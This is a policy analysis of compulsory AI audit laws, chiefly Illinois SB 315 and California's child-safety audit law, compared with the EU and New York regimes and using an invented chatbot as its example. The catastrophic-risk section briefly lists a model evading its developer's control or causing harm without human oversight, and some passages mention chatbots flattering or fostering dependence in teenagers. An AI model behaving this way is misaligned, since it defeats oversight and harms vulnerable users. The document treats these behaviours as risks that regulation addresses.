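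The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House voted 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both backed it, according to Malackowski and Malackowski's Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026).

Illinois Representative Daniel Didech, who became the bill's lead House sponsor, had earlier introduced a bill to require large chatbot providers to publish child protection plans. But the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* mentions third-party audits only for frontier developers.

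### Catastrophic risk and harm to one child

A "catastrophic risk" under SB 315 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
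- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations, the injuries would probably not be a catastrophe under the Illinois definition, because they would not have come from a single incident. Adam's Law covers harm to each teenager individually.

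Child safety audits can draw on much better evidence of how safeguards work in practice than audits of catastrophic risk can, because crises among teenagers are common enough to leave a record. The auditor of Marlow, the invented chatbot, could sample crises from a log, for example. Catastrophes are so rare that an auditor has few or no real cases to sample, and has to rely on tests, security measures and evidence of how managers make decisions.

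### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois audit covers Section 10 of the act, but not incident reporting or whistleblower protections, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it more broadly as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations.

Section 10 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer chooses most of the details. If it promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, the auditor must find out whether they did, but a developer that promises only internal tests does not breach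 its framework by omitting outside ones.

A developer can make an Illinois audit easier by promising less in its published framework, although publication puts some pressure on developers because anyone can compare a weak framework with a competitor's. Adam's Law gives operators less room to do this, because the statute sets duties such as the one-hour limit on sessions. Its duties to take "reasonable measures" are looser, but an operator can't decide what is reasonable by writing a lenient policy.

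Both laws use the phrase "designation and empowerment" of senior staff, which appeared earlier in SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The form of the child safety audit thus seems to come from bills about catastrophes, which may explain why it focuses on management and does not require an auditor to hold test conversations with the chatbot.

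The Illinois report must also contain several things that the operative version of Adam's Law leaves out:

- a conclusion on whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- recommendations for fixing any material deviation;
- the audit's methods and the information that the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the audit staff and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

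AB 1405, California's auditor registration law, fills only some of these gaps, and only from 2029.

Illinois also words the auditor's right of access more broadly than California does. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, while California's law uses the word "documentation". An auditor could argue that "materials" includes test systems or the model itself, though a developer would probably dispute that. Both laws let companies impose similar security rules on the auditor.

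### Who may audit in Illinois

An Illinois auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. AB 1405, by contrast, does not expressly ban such payments.

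Illinois is less strict in other respects. It has no register of auditors, no express ban on auditors reviewing their own work and no waiting period for a developer's former employees. A consultancy that helped write a developer's framework in 2027 could offer to audit it in 2028. The Illinois attorney general could argue that the consultancy is not "independent", as the law requires, but AB 1405 would plainly forbid a registered auditor from doing the same in California.

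Malackowski and Malackowski object that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The same objection was raised in the debate over AB 1405, and it has some merit in Illinois, where few firms have both formal audit experience and knowledge of how a model might help someone make a weapon. But only a handful of developers will need audits in 2028, and they can afford to assemble a team. The more serious problem is that auditing standards assume there are criteria to audit against, and here the developer writes most of them.

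California should be able to learn from the first Illinois audits, which can begin on January 1, 2028, a year before the first child safety audits are due. Some of the same firms will probably do both. Neither state requires an audit in 2027, though MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects it to be "the year of the AI audit". She may prove right about new legislation.

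### What the public can read

Illinois requires developers to publish far more than California requires of chatbot operators. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, a developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

An Illinois developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Readers could therefore check any summary the developer published against the auditor's own words. A California operator publishes only its own summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause".

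The support of OpenAI and Anthropic for SB 315 weakens the argument that publishing audit reports is unworkable for AI companies.

Before publishing a child safety report, an operator would have to remove children's private conversations. Publication would also carry a greater risk of lawsuits than in Illinois, where SB 315 gives private individuals no right to sue, but that risk is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting a child's identity.

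The Illinois act also gives regulators access to the report "with redactions", so they do not automatically receive the unredacted version. However, it exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to obtain some.

### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for failing to have an audit performed, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same rules apply if the developer fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

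These amounts are easier to predict than California's. The maximum penalty for Marlow's missed audit ranged from nothing to $1.5 billion, depending on which children counted as "affected". An Illinois developer's first missed audit carries at most $1 million in penalties.

That certainty makes the penalty weak. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit could cost at least as much as the penalty, so a company could save money by skipping the first one. OpenAI would earn back the $3 million maximum in about 40 minutes at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, since a missing audit report would be easy to notice.

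### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Illinois built its law on two earlier ones that have no audit duty. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects that Illinois later copied. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model.

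Under SB 53, a developer's transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none can report that. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance but doesn't require an outsider to verify them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments align the law with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

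The amendments also replaced New York's test based on computing power with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Levi and colleagues still list a $100 million computing-cost test for New York, which appears to come from the law before it was amended.

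The RAISE Act gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could ask for more detail in developers' reports, but adding a yearly audit by regulation would be a much bigger step.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents Illinois's audit requirement as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. California made a similar shift for chatbots but not for frontier models. California law will therefore require an independent check of OpenAI's crisis protocol for children, but any requirement for an outside check of its defenses against biological misuse would have to come from Illinois law.

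### California's privacy rules

California Privacy Protection Agency regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026 require yearly cybersecurity audits for businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant security risk. A business with more than $100 million in annual revenue must finish its first audit by April 1, 2028, and smaller businesses have until 2029 or 2030.

These cybersecurity audits deal with the theft or loss of data, not with what a chatbot says. An audit should reveal whether a hacker could easily steal the transcripts of teenagers' conversations with Marlow, but it would not reveal that Marlow flatters lonely teenagers.

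The regulations let a business use its own employees as auditors if they are qualified and independent of the people who run its security program. The business certifies to the agency each year that it has completed the audit, but does not have to publish the report. An internal auditor knows the systems well and costs less, but still depends on the company for a salary. Adam's Law requires an outside auditor.

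The same regulations require a business to assess privacy risks before it begins certain risky uses of personal information, including most processing of sensitive information. Data about children the business knows are under 16 counts as sensitive, so many chatbot operators will need an assessment. The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities that began before 2026, the first assessment is due by December 31, 2027.

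A privacy assessment could not replace the risk assessment under Adam's Law, because privacy intrusion is only one of the four harms the law covers. But Marlow's operator could sensibly use it for the privacy part and add its own tests for physical harm, emotional harm and discrimination.

### The EU's conformity assessments

The European Union's AI Act works more like product regulation. Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

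An ordinary companion chatbot does not need one. The act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and companionship is not among them. Some related products could qualify:

- a talking toy, if EU toy safety rules require an outside body to assess it;
- a voice companion designed to infer a child's emotions from the sound of the child's voice;
- a tutoring chatbot that grades students or decides which course they may enter.

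Even for high-risk systems, the company usually does the assessment itself. An outside body is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as certain toys and medical devices.

These duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027, at the latest, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as toys. Most companion chatbots fall outside the duties on either timetable.

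Other parts of the act do apply to them. Companies must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, and may not offer a system that exploits a child's age to distort the child's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. Regulators can investigate a suspected breach, but the company does not have to hire an auditor to look for one.

### Other laws on chatbots

Several states passed chatbot laws in 2026, but most rely on disclosures, age checks and crisis protocols. Colorado requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong, and the state attorney general's draft rules would accept largely the same methods as California. Checking a user's age does not assess the chatbot's risks. Washington and Oregon also regulate companion chatbots without requiring an outside child safety audit.

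WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists Connecticut, Virginia and California as states with an official framework for AI auditing that includes independent verification organizations. Such a framework can help a company find a credible auditor, but it does not by itself require the company to hire one.

Australia has a closer equivalent to California's risk assessment. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require providers of companion chatbots to assess the risk that their services will expose children to material such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, then apply protections that match the risk. As in California, providers assess their own products, but the Australian codes do not require an outside audit like the one in Adam's Law.

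The version of the federal Kids Online Safety Act that senators introduced in May 2025 would require platforms to publish yearly reports on risks to minors, based on independent audits. The requirement would apply only to platforms that mainly offer a forum for users' own posts and have more than 10 million monthly users in the United States, so it would cover Instagram but probably not a stand-alone chatbot.

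The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban AI companions for minors instead of requiring audits. The political mood in Washington also did not favor new audit duties in the fall of 2026. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in September to endorse a federal approach based on industry self-regulation.

### How the main regimes compare

The table covers the audit in Adam's Law and the nearest duty in each of the other main laws.

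| Law | Who is covered | Harm | Who checks | How often | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | Chatbot operators that admit children, with revenue of at least $500 million until 2032 | Harm to a child | Outside auditor | Every two years, and before some riskier updates | Operator's summary | $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophe | Outside auditor | Every year from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
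| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophe | The developer | At each major release | Framework and transparency report | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophe | The developer | At each major release | Framework and transparency report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California cybersecurity audits | Businesses whose data use poses significant security risk | Theft or loss of data | Internal or outside auditor | Every year | Nothing | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional or involving a child under 16 |
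| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Harm to health, safety or rights | Usually the provider | Before sale and after substantial modification | Database entry for most listed uses | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

One of the two main ways these laws time their checks is by calendar deadline. Such a deadline is easy to enforce because it is clear when a year has passed, but it ignores how much the product has changed. If an Illinois developer finishes an audit in January 2029 and releases a far more capable model in February, the next auditor may not look at that model for most of a year. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time of the release, but it writes that report itself.

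The Illinois act could allow an even longer wait, because it requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor's report. A developer that hired an auditor in December 2028 might not receive the findings until the middle of 2029.

Tying a check to a release makes it happen closer to the change. The EU does this for high-risk systems, and Adam's Law does it for risk assessments. An outside audit at every release would be impractical for a chatbot that changes several times a year, so California requires an early audit only when the operator's own assessment shows a higher risk. Illinois's yearly audit is less precisely timed but harder to avoid.

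### Whether one audit could serve Illinois and California

An audit done under another law can satisfy Adam's Law only if it has a "substantially similar scope." A standard Illinois audit almost certainly does not, because it examines only the management of catastrophic risk.

Under the definition in the final text on GovBuddy, a child safety audit assesses the controls "necessary for compliance with this chapter", so an audit that ignores most of the chapter's duties has a different scope, even if its methods are similar. This makes it difficult for an operator to argue that the clause refers to the type of audit, even though both laws cover internal controls and the authority of senior staff.

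Illinois does not accept California's audit either. Section 17 of SB 315 lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but not through another state's law. The federal rule would have to include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

One team could still do both audits. Suppose Marlow's operator trains its own frontier model and so comes under both laws. From 2028 through 2032, it would need five Illinois audits, plus regular child safety audits in 2028, 2030 and 2032. In each of those three years, the team could examine the shared controls once for both audits. Experts on weapons and cyberattacks would do the rest of the Illinois work, while others checked the protections for children.

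The team would have to meet the stricter rule on each point. From January 1, 2029, it must be on California's registry to do the child safety work. AB 1405, in the text on CalMatters, covers audits of compliance with "state law". In a California statute that presumably means California law, so an auditor who works only on the Illinois act should not have to register. If the company also asked that auditor to confirm compliance with SB 53, the auditor would probably have to register, because SB 53 is a California law.

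The operator would also have good reason to ask for two separate reports. Illinois requires a developer to publish its auditor's report and does not let it redact findings just because they are embarrassing. If the team put everything into one report, the operator might have to publish the child safety findings that California lets it keep confidential.

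## What compulsory audits have achieved so far

No auditor has yet carried out a child safety audit under Adam's Law, and the Illinois audits have not begun. The best evidence comes from three older mandates. In all three, as under Adam's Law, the company hires and pays its own outside reviewer.

| Mandate | Who needs a review | What the reviewer checks | How often | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
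| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain automated hiring tools | Whether the tool favors one sex or race | Every year | A summary with figures |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Compliance with the act | Every year | The report, minus confidential parts |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy orders | Companies that settled a privacy case | The company's privacy program | Usually every two years | Nothing automatically |

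### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Neither Local Law 144 nor Adam's Law sets a passing score. Under Local Law 144, an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it posts the result.

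Few employers posted audits or notices at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students checked 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

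A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. A tool is covered only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives to the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can't tell a violator from an exempt company.

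Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found much the same in a larger collection. They spent hundreds of hours searching for reports up to early November 2024 and found 44, containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law. But only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, which suggests that some employers either stopped using their tools or ignored the yearly deadline.

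Some employers paid for an audit and then did not publish it, according to several audit firms interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a companion to the Cornell study. Employers have a motive to withhold audits, because a low impact ratio on an employer's website could help a rejected applicant sue. One employer in the Cornell study had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

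The reports that appeared were very favorable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study fell below 0.8, while people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Either selective posting or measurement errors would explain the gap.

### What the bias audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected. This can happen even if only a small share of all ratios are low, because reports in the Cornell study averaged about 30 ratios each, and a few low ones can be spread over many audits.

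Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. If a tool advances 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, the women's impact ratio is 0.9. If the tool also rejected another 50 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio would be 0.6. Under similar worst-case assumptions about the unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios in the collection could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead had the same mix of races and sexes as the known applicants, the share would drop to 28%.

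Some audits had almost no connection to the employer's hiring. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. They also allow artificial test data if there is too little real data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could hardly reveal bias in the tool. Another auditor gave passing results even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

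Vague rules made some of this possible. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, New York's rules specify what an audit must report but largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also had trouble with the impact ratio, which the law defines by comparing each group with the most selected group. A ratio calculated this way cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

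### Whether New York enforced its law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice, but applicants who never received a notice may not know that software rejected them.

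The few who do complain may not get through. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The comptroller also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had posted audits. The department had found one problem, but the comptroller found at least 17 possible violations in the same material, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department's staff had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

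The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the comptroller's 17 findings. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

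The department has since become more aggressive generally. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the FTC. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

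Connecticut's new AI law draws on New York's but requires employers to give notice instead of conducting bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). An employer sued for discrimination there can still offer evidence of anti-bias testing.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools changed some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Avoiding the tools may have protected applicants from biased software, or it may have left them with biased human recruiters, whose decisions are not audited.

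### New York's lessons for Adam's Law

Adam's Law partly avoids New York's problem with coverage. Whether it covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do and whether children may use it, and anyone with an account can investigate both. A large public company can't easily hide that its revenue exceeds $500 million. If the auditor of an existing chatbot delivers the report on January 1, 2029, the operator must post its summary by April 1. A journalist could then check the websites of OpenAI, Google and Meta for the summaries in a few minutes.

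The extra audits before riskier updates are much more like New York's audits. Only the operator knows whether its risk assessment showed an increase in risk, so outsiders could not tell an operator that skipped a required audit from one that didn't need it. They would have the same problem with a private company whose revenue might be just under the threshold.

New York's law has stronger publication requirements than Adam's Law. Employers had to post selection rates and impact ratios from their bias audits, so Gerchick and colleagues could criticize the audits and the comptroller could recheck 32 of them. The public summary under Adam's Law does not have to include figures, so researchers could not check the first child safety audits in the same way.

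California's attorney general will receive a summary of every audit without having to search company websites, but this will help only if someone with the right expertise reads the summaries. New York's department had 32 published audits to review and still missed most of what the comptroller found.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to Adam's Law because its auditors check whether a company complies with a long list of duties, including some that protect minors. Article 37 requires a yearly audit of every platform and search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large.

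The independence rules are stricter than California's on several points. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterward. No firm may conduct these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must also answer the auditor's questions and give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, whereas Adam's Law guarantees access only to documentation.

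For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the opinion on the whole platform negative. This stops a platform from offsetting a serious failure with good results elsewhere, but it also makes the overall opinion nearly useless for comparing platforms. A company that left a field out of its advertising database could get the same opinion as one that ignored a danger to children, so readers have to look up the conclusion on each duty.

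If the opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to explain in writing how it will carry them out, or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and this response within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information. Adam's Law doesn't require operators to respond to their auditors.

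The first reports appeared in November 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits. Ernst & Young audited Meta's and Google's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X instead hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired the AI audit firm Holistic AI.

### What the European audits did for minors

The main duty toward minors, in Article 28, is to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect their privacy, safety and security. The commission did not publish detailed guidelines on this duty until July 2025, so the first round of auditors had to judge compliance without them. Under the commission's audit rules, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. An auditor may reject a benchmark, but has little to replace it with if the law requires only "appropriate" measures.

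A positive conclusion on Article 28 in the first round is weak evidence that children were safe on a platform, because it may show only that the platform did what it had decided was appropriate.

The commission began investigating platforms before any audit report was public. It opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024, partly over addictive design and the protection of minors, and a similar one of Meta in May. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations broke the law. In its preliminary view, TikTok had also not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including minors, and had disregarded signs such as the time that minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejects the findings.

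TikTok had by then been through two yearly audits and still had the features. This suggests that yearly audits were not enough to make a platform give up features that keep people watching. The auditors may have criticized the features without being able to remove them.

The commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, charging X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, the platform's advertising database and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern minors. That investigation, which began in December 2023, also predated the first audits.

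It is hard to tell how much the audits improved anything, because platforms were responding to auditors, investigators and new guidelines at the same time. The best argument for the European system is that it leaves records researchers can use to answer this question. They can take a recommendation from one year's report, read the platform's reply, and check whether the next auditor found the problem again.

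Critics had raised two main concerns before the first reports came out. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors could become dependent on the few very large companies that need these audits. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits push platforms toward whatever is easy to standardize and count, which in content moderation could mean faster decisions rather than better ones.

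Both problems could affect Adam's Law. It too will give auditors only a few clients before 2032. Keller's concern applies to the duties on flattery and emotional dependence, because an operator could hold many staff training sessions without making its chatbot less flattering or less likely to encourage dependence. It applies less to the one-hour session limit and the ban on default notifications, where the thing that is easy to count is also the law's goal.

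The EU has another check on auditors who rely too much on a platform's own data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from very large platforms to study risks to the public. California legislators removed a comparable provision from SB 1119 in August 2026.

### The FTC's privacy assessments and Facebook

When a company settles a privacy case, the FTC often requires it to set up a privacy program and have an outsider assess the program every two years, typically for 20 years. These assessments resemble child safety audits in that they examine a company's internal controls more than the harm to its users.

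Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. The order became final in 2012 and required a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" to certify whether Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 was favorable. In December 2015, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A personality quiz app had collected the data about the people who installed it and about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. It asked for the data to be deleted but did not start telling those users until April 2018.

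PwC can partly defend its assessment because the app had collected most of the data in 2014, before the assessment period began, and Facebook's rules at the time allowed apps to gather information about users' friends. Passing the data on to Cambridge Analytica broke those rules. But Facebook responded to the leak during the assessment period, and a privacy program that can't establish where millions of people's data has gone isn't working well.

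Part of the explanation is that, in these assessments, the company's management described its privacy program and asserted that it was effective, and the assessor gave an opinion on that assertion. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), by the privacy lawyer Megan Gray, points out that this was not an audit in the ordinary sense. An assessor could check every control management listed without asking whether any were missing.

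An earlier PwC assessment came closer to the problem. In 2013, five years before the scandal, PwC found only limited evidence that Facebook had checked whether certain phone makers followed its rules on user data, The New York Times reported in November 2018. The overall assessment was still favorable, and the passage about phone makers was blacked out in the version that the FTC released to the public.

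In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the 2012 order and rewrote the rules for the company's assessor. The FTC can now approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead it. The assessor must do its own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what managers say. It also reports to a committee of independent directors.

The new version seems to have worked better. Facebook went from favorable assessments to a critical one after the FTC changed the rules on evidence and oversight. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy program that posed "substantial risks to the public". The agency cited them when it proposed to bar Meta, Facebook's parent company, from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta called the proposal a political stunt. Identifying the weaknesses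 did not by itself fix them, and the assessor may also have been more careful because the earlier failure was widely known.

People remember the Facebook case because the assessment failed, so it isn't evidence of how often such assessments fail. It does show that a company can have a very large failure despite a favorable opinion on its internal controls.

Adam's Law avoids part of this weakness because the statute lists what an operator must do. The auditor of Marlow, the invented chatbot from earlier examples, could not accept a list of controls that left out the crisis protocol. The audit report must also describe material deviations, so an auditor who found what PwC found in 2013 would have to decide whether it was material instead of mentioning it in passing.

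SB 1119 has no equivalent of the most useful changes from 2019. It doesn't stop an auditor from relying mainly on managers' statements, and it doesn't let California's attorney general approve or replace an operator's auditor. From 2029, AB 1405 will require registered auditors to supply the evidence for their results, which should help. The passage that the FTC blacked out is also a reason for caution about the summaries. Marlow's operator will write both summaries itself, and it could make a serious finding hard to notice without redacting anything.

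### Whether audits change what companies do

The clearest evidence that an audit's design can change a company's conduct comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. *Null Compliance* cites research on this system as evidence that auditors sometimes report false data. Esther Duflo and three other economists described an experiment on the system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

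Researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

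This is better evidence than anything from New York, Europe or the FTC, because the researchers assigned plants to the new system at random. But they changed several things at once, so the effect of the payment can't be separated from that of the repeat measurements. The evidence also applies less well to chatbots, because smoke from a chimney is easier to measure than a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

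Adam's Law keeps the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the company chooses and pays its auditor. Repeat checks of the audits would be easier to add than a central fund to pay auditors. After an operator posts its audit summary, the attorney general's office could open a few accounts with age signals that identify the user as a teenager, and test some of the protections the audit covered. The comptroller in New York did something similar by rereading 32 audits, which revealed how poor the city's oversight was.

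Publicity can change conduct as well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives two examples in its case for AI audits. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which led to a reevaluation of its use. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping favored white faces over Black ones, and the company confirmed it. Both discoveries came from outsiders who could examine the system's output and publish their findings, not from compulsory audits.

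## Court challenges and federal preemption

A court ruling or an act of Congress could end the audit requirement before the first audits are due on January 1, 2029. Companies could argue that parts of Adam's Law violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Congress could also preempt the law, which means overriding it with a federal one.

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 1119 as of early December 2026, but the law is less than three months old, so it is too early to read much into that. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued over an earlier California child safety law three months after the governor signed it.

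### The Design Code's impact assessments

That earlier law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, covers online services that children are likely to use. Like Adam's Law, it required companies to study the risks to children before launch and then reduce them. Each company had to write an impact assessment covering, among other things, whether its service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The company also had to give the assessment to the attorney general on written request.

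A federal judge blocked the entire California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in September 2023. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted most of that injunction but kept the act's required assessments blocked. They reasoned that the requirement compelled speech by making companies give their opinion on what might harm children, and that it pushed companies to remove lawful material. In a passage quoted by AEI, the judges objected that California was trying to "indirectly censor the material available to children online" by leaving companies to decide what was harmful.

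The judges applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws meet this standard. Challengers also usually struggle to block a law for everyone rather than for one company, but NetChoice succeeded here because every covered business had the same duty to "opine on and mitigate" the risk.

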